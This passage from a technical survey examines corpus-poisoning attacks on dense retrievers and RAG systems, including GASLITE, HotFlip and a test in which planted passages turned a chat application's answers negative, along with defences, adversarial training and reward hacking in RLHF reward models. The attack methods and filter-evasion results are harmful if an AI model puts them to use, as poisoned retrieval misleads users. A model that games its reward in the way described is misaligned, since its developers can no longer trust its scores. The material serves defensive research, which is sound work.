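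CertDR builds its random copies from the same synonym dictionary as the attack, but *RobustMask* (2025) points out that in practice the defender does not know how an attacker will choose substitutes. This newer certified method depends less on synonym lists because it hides random words instead of replacing them. When the mask covers every altered word, the model receives the same text as it would without the attack, whatever the new words were. If the masks hide 90% of the words, for example, they cover a single altered word nine times in ten, so averaging over many masks limits how much that word can change the score.

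*RobustMask* certified more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. This figure is a share of individual documents, while CertDR's percentages are shares of whole lists, so the two are not directly comparable. The analysis still covers only word substitution, not insertion, which also shifts every word that follows.

Work on the vector approach has continued with attacks that write whole documents. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a small training trial with an attack fast enough to produce many examples in advance. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages, generated one adversarial document from each passage, and trained the dense retriever SimLM to treat these documents as irrelevant. The attack's rate of reaching first place fell by a relative 7.9% on average, which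 would take a rate of 50% to about 46%. The training therefore gave little protection, but it did not harm ordinary retrieval, where average nDCG@10 on six collections rose by 0.002.

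## Training retrievers against passages planted in the collection

An attacker who targets an image classifier makes small changes to a legitimate picture, so the defender knows which pictures to search and what answer the network should give for each. A passage planted in a searched collection has no original to stay close to. Researchers have measured attacks that use planted passages in detail and found them very effective. The few attempts to train dense retrievers against these attacks have achieved little, partly because strong attacks are slow to compute and the experiments were small.

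### Why there is no ball to defend

Suppose an attacker may add up to B passages to a collection C. Mądry and colleagues' objective then becomes

min over θ of E [ max over P of L(θ, q, C + P) ]

where q is a query and P is any set of up to B planted passages. The attacker no longer chooses a small change δ, and the only limits are on the number of passages and their length. BERT builds text from a vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces, so there are about 10⁴⁴⁸ possible passages of 100 pieces.

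The size of the set of possible passages doesn't by itself rule out adversarial training, since PGD works on a ball of pixel changes that is also far too large to search completely. Choosing the loss is a bigger problem. Every image in a small ball around a picture of a panda should be labeled "panda", but possible passages include both spam and excellent answers that the collection lacks, which a search system should rank first. A retriever whose results never changed when someone added a passage would resist every attack, but it would be useless because it could never return those new answers. For the same reason, a defender can't use PIAT's goal of keeping the order of results unchanged.

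The defender therefore has to decide which new passages do not deserve a high rank. Some cases are easy, because any reader would see that an insult followed by a jumble of words should not rank first for a question about phone batteries.

A false passage on the right subject is harder to classify. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) give the example of a planted passage that answers the question "Where is Mount Everest located?" with Spain. Dense retrievers learn to find text similar in meaning to the query, so by that standard they are correct to rank this passage highly, even though its claim is false. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no retrieval-stage defence can stop such a passage, because nothing marks it as harmful until a language model writes an answer from it. They add that training with more hard negatives, meaning irrelevant passages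 that look relevant, might help a little.

### How far planted passages get

Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted passages could reach the top results even for queries the attacker had never seen. Their attack adapted HotFlip, an older method that uses the gradient to choose word replacements, and many later studies reused it. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspected that testing with this attack made retrievers look safer than they were, so they built a stronger attack called GASLITE.

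An attacker with a sample of n queries wants a passage that scores highly for all of them. If the queries have vectors q₁ to qₙ and the passage has vector p, the average score is

(q₁·p + q₂·p + … + qₙ·p) / n = q̄·p

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. Raising the average score is therefore the same as matching a single vector. Calculating q̄ is trivial, but finding real text whose vector matches it is difficult, and GASLITE uses the gradient to guide that search. With several passages to plant, the attacker groups similar queries and aims one passage at the average of each group. The attack needs the retriever's weights and some sample queries, but no access to the collection.

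The average score is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, since a passage could score fairly well for every query without reaching the top ten for any. But Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages with higher average scores appeared near the top more often.

They tested nine popular retrievers on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. An attack succeeded on a query if at least one planted passage, made up of a fixed message and optimised words, reached the top ten:

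| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | GASLITE | Zhong and colleagues' attack | Pasting in sample queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine | 27% to 100% | 31% to 96% |
| Sample queries on one subject | 10 | Over 50% on six of nine | Lower on all nine | Lower on all nine |
| A broad sample of 25,000 queries | 100 | 5% to 20% on most | Under 6% | 0% |

For a single known query, GASLITE's passage always came first. The middle row is the most realistic, because someone promoting a product or attacking a public figure can guess what people will ask about but not how they will word it. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, gave the attack half of the queries on each, and tested it on the other half. Ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection, were enough to reach the top ten for most of the unseen queries on most retrievers, and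 the top 100 for nearly all queries on every retriever.

In every case GASLITE's success rate on these subjects was more than 1.4 times that of either older attack. The gap can be much larger for a single query. On GTR-T5, one of the nine retrievers, Zhong and colleagues' attack reached the top ten for 27% of known queries, while just pasting in the query did so for 57%. A defender who tested only with that attack would have thought GTR-T5 fairly robust, although GASLITE succeeds on it every time. Much of the difference arises because Zhong and colleagues' attack optimises a list of word pieces. Once those pieces become ordinary text, the retriever may split the text into different pieces, and the optimised passage is lost. GASLITE discards candidates that would not survive this conversion.

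To measure how much GASLITE could improve, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by inserting the average vectors directly, without finding text that produces them. GASLITE achieved most of this ideal attack's success on every retriever. A better search for words would therefore add little, although an attack with a different objective could still do better.

#### Tests closer to real use

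The planted passages also worked on collections and questions that the attack had not used. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that retrieves passages for a language model, and inserted the ten Potter passages they had made from MS MARCO queries. The application cut the books into chunks, which mixed many of the planted passages with ordinary text. Even so, a planted passage appeared in the three retrieved chunks for 65% of 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the same message without the optimised words. The model's answers turned negative about Harry Potter for 35% of the questions.

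A second test added ten ordinary advertisements for an invented phone brand to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting its competitors. The advertisements never reached the top ten results for questions about buying a phone. With optimised words added, they did so for 76% of the questions, about as often as the collection's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone.

Filters for unnatural wording and for unusually long vectors caught the basic attack. Adapted versions kept most of their success against the wording filter and still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries despite the length filter.

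### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Contriever, a retriever that many earlier studies used as their test case, is exceptionally vulnerable to planted passages. A single planted passage reached its top ten for 100% of the queries on a subject. Results on Contriever are therefore a poor guide to other retrievers, and a defence that works on it may fix a problem that others don't have.

Its main weakness is probably its scoring rule, the dot product, which rewards long vectors. Take a query at (1, 0), a planted passage at (3, 4) and a relevant one at (0.9, 0.1):

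| | Dot product with the query | Length of vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage (3, 4) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Relevant passage (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The planted passage scores highest by dot product, although its vector points in quite a different direction from the query's, but it does not score highest by cosine. A long enough vector can score highest by dot product for any query it points even slightly towards, so one passage can be retrieved for many different questions.

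GASLITE exploited this without being explicitly programmed to. On Contriever, its passages had an average dot product of 3.45 with the target query, against 1.41 for passages that contained the query itself. GASLITE's passages had much longer vectors than ordinary passages, and across the dot-product retrievers, longer vectors were associated with higher attack success rates. Some dot-product retrievers resisted this lengthening much better than Contriever, and Ben-Tov and Sharif could not explain why. Contriever had also not been trained on MS MARCO, so unfamiliar queries may partly explain its weakness.

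Switching to cosine similarity removes the advantage of longer embedding vectors but does not make a retriever safe. Five of the nine retrievers already used it, and on all five, GASLITE's passages ranked first for every known query.

#### Crowded vectors

Among the cosine retrievers, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and Ben-Tov and Sharif linked this to how evenly each model spreads its vectors. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. In E5, though, even unrelated texts have similar vectors, a property called anisotropy. Before any optimisation, the attackers' messages had an average cosine of 0.69 with randomly chosen queries in E5, compared with 0.02 in MiniLM.

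Crowding could help an attacker because one passage can then be close to many queries. If two queries are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), a passage pointing halfway between them has a cosine of 0.8 with each. If they are further apart, at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), no passage can have a cosine above about 0.5 with both, so the attacker may need a separate passage for each.

This explanation is incomplete, because crowding also brings the legitimate passages closer to the queries, and a planted passage has to outrank them. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation and leave open whether it is causal. They suggest that training a retriever to spread its vectors more evenly might make attacks harder.

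### Retrievers built on large language models

Many of the best retrievers now start from a large language model instead of a smaller network like BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked six of these and two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. They planted 50 passages of 50 word pieces each in collections of millions, using a HotFlip attack with full access to the weights. The attack learned from training queries, and the test used a broad set of other queries. These are the shares of test queries with a planted passage in the top 20:

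| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older design) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older design) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Almost any retriever would look far safer than Contriever, and the newer ones do. Their advantage over BGE-M3 is smaller and less consistent. BGE-M3 resisted the attack less well than all six newer retrievers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed on MS MARCO. Within the Qwen3 family, larger retrievers seem to be safer. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% on the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to 11.0% on the largest (8 billion).

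GTE's row of zeros shows only that one attack failed against it, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. Li and colleagues did not use GASLITE, which succeeded on every known query against retrievers where the HotFlip attack often failed. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 retriever, the planted passages reached the top ten for every known query. For queries on one subject, the retriever was about as vulnerable as the average of the nine retrievers they tested. Stella, another retriever built on a language model, was only slightly more robust. These results do not prove that GTE would also fail against GASLITE.

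Li and colleagues also planted the passages made for each retriever in the collections searched by all the others. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair, even with Contriever as the target. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever therefore gains little by reusing passages made for another. Training a substitute model on the target's results could work much better, but they did not test it.

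They found some further support for the role of crowding on MS MARCO, where retrievers that gave passages more similar vectors were easier to poison. The correlation was 0.91, but it was measured across only seven models, excluding Contriever, and the link stood out only on that collection.

They then tried to spread the vectors by training a small Qwen3 retriever with a penalty on similar passage vectors. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14 and retrieval was just as good as before. The retriever still did no better with misspelt or reworded queries. Changing a geometric property may therefore not change robustness, even when the two correlate strongly. The experiment did not include planted passages, so nobody yet knows whether spreading the vectors would stop GASLITE.

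### Training on planted passages

Ben-Tov and Sharif note that strong attacks can be used to build defences, as PGD was for image classifiers, but they did not train a retriever on GASLITE's passages. Existing training experiments used other attacks.

#### Nonsense that imitates a relevant passage

The small trial in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* fine-tuned the retriever SimLM on 7,000 adversarial documents, made with an attack that needs no queries. The attack takes a real document and searches for text that shares few of its words but has almost the same vector. The resulting text is mostly nonsense, but the retriever ranks it close to the original for any query. Fine-tuning then trains the retriever to rank the real document above the imitation, which resembles the anti-collapse triplet used in image retrieval.

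The trial's 7.9% relative fall in attack success is for a "top-1" attack, which imitates the first result for some query. The name does not refer to the position the planted document reaches. An attack counts as successful if the planted document ranks above at least one relevant document. Before training, attacks succeeded for 98% of queries on one collection and 4% on another, mainly because the collections differ in how many relevant documents each query has.

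Even this small improvement is hard to interpret, because the researchers don't report whether they generated new attacks against the retrained model or reused the old documents. If they reused them, a new attack might succeed as often as before. They also call the experiment preliminary, and 7,000 examples are few compared with the half a million training queries in MS MARCO.

Computation is the main obstacle to doing more. The attack takes just under two minutes per document, about a quarter of the time the fastest version of HotFlip needs, but generating 7,000 documents one after another would still take more than nine days. Mądry and colleagues' method would regenerate them on every pass through the data. Generating the documents once and reusing them is feasible, but the retriever may just learn to recognise those documents, much as FGSM-trained classifiers learned to recognise one kind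 of change.

#### False versions of the right answer

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a MiniLM retriever on false but on-topic passages, the kind that Pathmanathan and colleagues argue no retriever can be expected to catch. They had a language model rewrite correct passages by adding invented facts, reversing key claims or inserting faulty reasoning. They then trained the retriever with a triplet loss, like the one used for image retrieval. The wrong passage was a false rewrite of the correct one in 30% of the triplets and a random passage in the rest.

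For testing, they replaced between 5% and 30% of the passages for 1,000 Natural Questions queries with false versions. An attack succeeded if a false passage ranked above the correct one and also misled the language model that wrote the answer. Only queries for which the system had retrieved a false passage counted. The published rates correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

| Share poisoned | Queries counted | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
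|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

Kumar and colleagues highlight the 10% condition, where adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, a difference of two queries. In the other three conditions the adversarially trained retriever did worse, and over all four it let through 30 attacks, compared with 23 for the other retriever. Differences of this size could easily be chance. If both retrievers had a true rate of 7%, a test on 69 queries would usually give between one and nine successful attacks. Each condition also comes from a single training run, so the table can't show whether the training helps or harms.

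Ordinary retrieval did improve. With 10% of passages poisoned, the adversarially trained retriever placed the correct passage in its top five for 31.9% of queries, compared with 25.9% after ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages answer the training queries, in which case the gain would not carry over to new questions.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training on NFCorpus, a medical collection unlike the training data, with 30% of the passages poisoned. The attack success rate was 0.008 after ordinary training and 0.007 after adversarial training, or about 20 and 17 of 2,481 queries. Although this test was much larger, it is weak evidence against the defence, because both retrievers hardly worked on this collection. They placed the correct passage in the top five for only about 2% of queries, and so few attacks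 succeeded after ordinary training that even a good defence would have had little to prevent. Kumar and colleagues do not claim a benefit outside the training domain.

Another of their experiments suggests why this kind of training is difficult. They trained a BERT classifier to tell false passages from correct ones by their text alone. On Natural Questions, about 85% of the passages it flagged were false, but it caught fewer than a quarter of all the false ones. Most of the rewrites apparently contained few clues in their wording. A retriever faces much the same problem, and it must also turn each passage into a vector before the query is available.

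The two experiments therefore test different things, since SimLM was trained on nonsense passages, which clearly should not rank highly, and MiniLM on readable falsehoods that no one had optimised to rank highly. Neither retriever was trained on passages like those GASLITE produces, in which a readable message is followed by words chosen to match many queries at once.

### Defences that leave the retriever unchanged

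Retraining the passage encoder also requires recomputing the vector of every passage in the collection. Several recent defences instead keep the retriever's weights fixed and change how the system uses the retriever's scores.

#### Splitting and masking passages

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences against attacks that add optimised text to an otherwise irrelevant document. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, usually five, and computes a vector for each. It then averages the vectors in groups, for example every possible group of three, runs a separate search with each set of averages, and returns the documents that appear in the most result lists. If the fragment containing the attacker's text scores 0.9 and the others 0.1, a group of three that includes it scores only 0.37.

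RAGMask takes the top candidates for a query, hides a few words at a time, and measures how far each document's score falls. If hiding a stretch of text lowers the score by more than a set threshold, RAGMask removes that text, then ranks the shortened documents again. However, a relevant passage's score may also depend on a few words, such as the name the user asked about.

Both defences stopped most attacks. On Natural Questions with Contriever, four attacks succeeded 78% to 91% of the time without a defence, 0% to 6% with RAGPart using groups of three, and 4% to 9% with RAGMask. Two of the attacks produce readable text, one by pasting in the query and the other by having a language model rewrite the document. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is, missed both because the altered documents read more smoothly than the originals.

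Ordinary retrieval got worse, especially with RAGPart. The share of queries for which Contriever found a correct document fell from 78% to 54%. For ANCE, another dense retriever, it fell from 55% to 18%. A system that returned random documents would also have a very low attack success rate, so the reduction in attack success is less meaningful for ANCE, which lost two thirds of its correct results.

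RAGMask reduced Contriever's share of correct results only from 78% to 69%, but that test hid one word piece at a time, while the attack tests above hid ten. A separate test on financial questions measured both retrieval and attack success with the same settings. Hiding 25 pieces at a time, with a threshold of 0.05, lowered the share of queries with a correct result from 74% to 71% and the attack's success rate from 95% to 9%. Doubling the threshold fully restored ordinary retrieval but let 22% of the attacks through. The better settings look promising, although the researchers chose them by comparing results on the same attack.

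None of the attacks was designed to defeat the defences. An attacker who knew about RAGPart could optimise the average of several fragments instead of the whole document. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that this would require fragments with unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to spot. They did test an attack that spread its optimised words throughout the document, and RAGPart remained effective, but that attack was still optimised for the score without the defence. Given how easily GASLITE was adapted to other filters, the low success rates are best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

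#### Looking for unstable scores

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, use gradients to spot planted passages instead of training on them. Their idea is that an optimised passage may depend on a few fragile features, so its score should react erratically when part of the text or the network drops out. ProGRank repeats the scoring several times with random parts switched off. Each time, it computes the gradient of the score with respect to a small group of the retriever's weights, and then measures how well the gradients agree:

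consistency = length of the average gradient / root-mean-square length of the gradients

The first measure is 1 for two identical gradients, 0.71 for gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for opposite gradients. The second is how far individual gradients are from the average. ProGRank lowers the score of passages that do badly on these measures, mainly among the highest-ranked candidates, since the others could not reach the top results.

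On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, ProGRank reduced the share of queries with a planted passage in the top 50 to around 30%, and the improvement on HotpotQA was larger. Yin and colleagues report that it also still worked against the adaptive attacks they tried. It keeps the text of every passage intact, unlike RAGMask, and can use a substitute model if the real retriever's weights are unavailable. Yin and colleagues don't claim that all planted passages are unstable, and there is no obvious reason why a plainly written, unoptimised false passage would be unstable.

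#### Checking each passage's effect on the answer

The second part of RAGuard deals with false passages after retrieval, which Pathmanathan and colleagues think is the right stage to handle them. The language model first answers the question using all five retrieved passages, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. A passage is suspect if leaving it out changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. The system removes the most suspicious passage before writing the final answer.

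This filter was tested on Natural Questions with 10% and 30% of passages poisoned, and no attack succeeded. The result was the same for the ordinary and the adversarially trained retriever, so the training added no measurable protection beyond the filter's. The filter can also remove a correct passage, since a correct passage may influence the answer as strongly as a poisoned one. With 30% of passages poisoned, it reduced the share of queries with the correct passage in the adversarially trained retriever's top five from 31.8% to 27.4%.

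The filter requires six answers per question instead of one, and an attacker could easily evade it by planting two passages that make the same false claim. Removing either one then leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues describe a version that removes several passages in turn, but have not yet measured how well it works. Their main tests had at most one false passage among the five retrieved for each query, while GASLITE's attackers routinely planted ten.

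## Which training protects against which attack

Researchers trained and tested most of the text defences described so far on just one kind of attack each. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) instead tests six training methods against the same set of attacks. Training rankers on either altered words or inserted sentences made them harder to fool with that kind of attack, but did not reliably help against the other. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, although an attacker with access to the hardened retriever's weights could still push an irrelevant passage to the top of its results every time.

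### One definition of failure for three kinds of model

The experiments cover dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to answer better. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual loss, which has the same form as a dense retriever's contrastive loss, with the preferred answer as the relevant passage and the rejected one as the only irrelevant passage. The two kinds of model could plausibly have similar weaknesses as a result.

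Tamber and colleagues use one criterion for all three: an irrelevant passage must not outscore a relevant one, and a rejected answer must not outscore the preferred one. A tester can check this by comparing two scores, without deciding whether a text is harmful. Planted passages are difficult to defend against because the defender has to decide which new texts deserve a high rank. The criterion avoids some of this difficulty because the tester starts from a passage that human assessors have already graded as irrelevant, and alters it in ways that should not turn it into an answer.

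There are five attacks. In the published examples, the query is "is caffeine an narcotic" and the irrelevant passage is about trees:

- String edits misspell, repeat and scramble words, with no help from the gradient. After 407 edits to its second half, the tree passage ranked first in an undefended retriever.
- Gradient-guided swaps use HotFlip to choose replacement tokens (words or pieces of words). This took 40 swaps and also produced nonsense.
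- Masked-model swaps take their replacements from a language model trained to fill gaps in text. This took 113 swaps, and the result is more readable, with a passage in which "rats rapidly begin craving coffee".
- Sentence injection adds unrelated material, such as an advertisement for a health product, to a highly relevant passage. It succeeds if the passage's score rises.
- Query injection inserts the query itself into an irrelevant passage. It succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

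The first three attacks succeed on a retriever only if the altered passage ranks above all 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, and on a reranker only if it ranks above the other candidates in a list of 100. This standard is much stricter than in the word substitution studies, where a rise of one place was enough. But the attacker also has far more freedom, and can make up to 512 edits without keeping the text readable.

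A successful defence against sentence injection removes the benefit of adding an advertisement to a passage. The passage may still rank near the top with the advertisement in it, because it was relevant to begin with.

### How the models were trained

Most of the methods add a hinge penalty to the ordinary training loss. In its basic form, this is

penalty = w · max(0, s(altered text) − s(reference text))

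where s is the model's score for a text, and the reference is the text that the altered one should not outscore. If the reference scores 0.30 and the altered text 0.34, the penalty is 0.04w. If the altered text scores 0.28, the penalty is zero, however close the two scores are. Perturbation-invariant training tries to keep the whole ranking unchanged, while the hinge only requires that the alteration doesn't pay off. The weight w sets the strength of the training, and Tamber and colleagues tried each method at three strengths.

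The first four methods train separately on string edits, HotFlip swaps, injected content and paraphrases, in which a language model rewords a text without changing its meaning. The fifth uses PGD to shift the token vectors, with ε setting the strength. The sixth combines all of these except paraphrasing, which had given little protection.

Their version of PGD takes only one step from a random start, which makes it closer to Wong and colleagues' fast training than to Mądry and colleagues' many-step method. The PGD results below are therefore weak evidence about what training with a many-step attack on token vectors could achieve.

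The other training attacks must be fairly weak too, because training leaves no time for a long search on every example. A full HotFlip search against one reward model took about 24 hours on a high-end GPU for only 300 answers. Combined training took about 20 hours on one such GPU for the retriever and about 40 hours on four for the reranker. The defenders therefore trained on attacks that need little compute and tested with attacks that need much more, which is a good way to measure robustness.

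### What carries over from one attack to another

To see which training helps against which attack, Tamber and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the strength of the training and the model's robustness. A value of 1 means that robustness rose with every increase in strength, and 0 means that there was no trend. In this table a positive number always means that stronger training went with more robustness (the published version gives the injection rows the opposite sign):

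| Model and attack | Trained on string edits | Trained on HotFlip swaps | One-step PGD | Trained on injection | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: string edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: HotFlip swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: masked-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
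| Retriever: query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker: string edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker: HotFlip swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: masked-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: sentence injection | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: query injection | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

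Training on string edits or HotFlip swaps helped against all three attacks that alter existing text. For the retriever, string edits gave slightly more protection than the gradient-guided swaps, even against HotFlip attacks. The reranker resisted HotFlip better after training on HotFlip swaps, but string edits also helped. This is convenient for defenders, because string edits take little compute to generate and need no gradient.

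The same training ranged from mildly helpful to harmful against injection. For the reranker, the lightest string-edit training raised the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 28.9%. A likely reason is that training on scrambled text teaches the model to treat damaged wording as a cue not to raise the score, and a well-written injected advertisement lacks that cue.

These correlations show how consistent a trend is, not how large. The correlation for one-step PGD against sentence injection is 0.58, yet the strongest PGD training only lowered the attack's success rate on the retriever from 31.2% to 27.0%, whereas the strongest injection training lowered it to 4.5%.

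The next table gives the sizes of the effects at medium strength. For the first three attacks, the number in brackets is the average number of steps that the attack needed, with one edit per step, rounded to a whole number. Ranking quality is nDCG@10 (nDCG over the top ten results, here multiplied by 100), averaged over twelve test sets:

| Model and training | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Ranking quality |
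|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% | 4.3% | 57.0 |
| String edits | 94.8% (161) | 100% (20) | 100% (39) | 29.5% | 3.5% | 57.4 |
| HotFlip swaps | 99.7% (66) | 100% (18) | 100% (35) | 30.2% | 3.7% | 56.8 |
| One-step PGD | 98.6% (80) | 100% (17) | 100% (36) | 28.2% | 4.0% | 58.1 |
| Injection | 99.3% (64) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 10.2% | 1.7% | 57.0 |
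| Combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% | 1.3% | 57.7 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.1% | 61.5 |
| String edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.1% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 3.0% | 61.5 |
| One-step PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.3% | 62.2 |
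| Injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

For the retriever, combined training cut the success of sentence injection by two thirds, about as much as training on injection alone. HotFlip still succeeded every time, but needed 24.2 swaps on average instead of 16.2. The extra eight swaps add little work for an attacker who has the weights, though each one makes the passage look a little stranger to a reader or a spam filter.

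The reranker gained much more than the retriever. Sentence injection almost stopped working, and HotFlip needed about two and a half times as many swaps. This is possibly because a reranker processes the query and the passage together, so it can learn that an advertisement is unrelated to the question, while a retriever must compress the whole passage into one vector before any query arrives. The reranker was also a newer and larger model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, against 110 million for the retriever), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

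The reranker trained only on HotFlip swaps resisted HotFlip better than the one trained with the combined methods, with the attack needing 178 swaps instead of 151. But it had no protection against injected sentences.

### Reward models and reward hacking

Reward models only partly follow this pattern. Injection training also made a reward model with 3 billion weights more robust to string edits and swaps, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.64. After combined training, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 62.7% for string edits, from 95.3% to 64.7% for HotFlip swaps, and from 2.3% to 0.03% for sentence injection. The model's average accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

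A reward model needs to be robust even if no outsider attacks it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers repeatedly adjust a language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model tends to learn to produce such answers, exploiting the error much as an attacker would. Ono and colleagues describe this result, known as reward hacking, as a reward that keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stagnates or falls. Developers usually limit reward hacking by penalizing the language model's drift from its starting point.

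Tamber and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with an ordinary reward model and once with a hardened one. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the two versions' answers to 1,774 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It chose the hardened setup's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary setup's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty on drift, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. On a scale from −2 to 2, the hardened setup's average advantage was 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one. Both advantages are statistically significant but small.

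The language model also drifted less when it trained against the hardened reward model, as one would expect if there were fewer mistakes to exploit, but this is indirect evidence about reward hacking. Training with the ordinary reward model also improved the answers, which beat the original language model's in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 39.2%. So training didn't go badly wrong with the ordinary reward model, and the experiment doesn't show how the hardened one would do when reward hacking is severe.

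Greater accuracy could explain some of the advantage, since medium-strength hardening raised the larger reward model's average accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because high-strength hardening left accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.1%, and the resulting language model did about as well.

Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and trusts it less where it seems fragile. For each prompt, Ono and colleagues generate a group of answers and compare each answer's score with the group average. An answer above the average becomes more likely after training, and one below it becomes less likely, so the worst mistake is to get the sign of the difference wrong. They estimate how easily the sign could flip:

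radius = |score − group average| / distance between the answer's features and the average features

The reward model's last layer turns a set of numbers, the answer's features, into a score. The radius is the smallest change to that layer's weights that would move the answer's score from above average to below, or the reverse. Training multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/radius. With ε = 0.05, an answer that scores 0.5 above average at a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and keeps 80% of its influence. An answer only 0.1 above average at the same distance has a radius of 0.05 and loses all of it.

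In most of the paper's tests, this method did better than several alternatives, including one that uses several reward models at once. The tests did not include an adversarially trained reward model, so it isn't clear whether this method or adversarial training works better.

A larger reward model does not reliably substitute for either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. HotFlip succeeded 86.3% of the time on the smallest, 68.3% on the middle one and 88.0% on the largest, and sentence injection worked best on the largest. Among the Qwen3 retrievers that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, larger models were mostly safer from planted passages and also handled misspelt queries better. On Natural Questions, misspellings lowered ranking quality by 17.4% for the smallest retriever and 10.1%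 for the largest.

### How a small attack budget flatters a defence

An attack success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues show this by attacking two retrievers with string edits, one with ordinary training and one with the strongest string-edit training. The attack is a beam search, which keeps the best few versions of the passage, tries several further edits on each, and repeats. The smaller search keeps 8 versions, tries 8 edits on each, and stops after 128 steps. The larger search keeps 16, tries 16 on each, and stops after 512:

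| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| String-edit training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The defence seems to stop almost nine tenths of the successful attacks when the attacker uses the smaller search, but with the larger search it stops only about a fifth on the same model. The larger search examines up to 131,072 candidate texts per passage, compared with 8,192 for the smaller one, and requires only more computer time. An even larger search might raise the attack's success rate above 78.0%.

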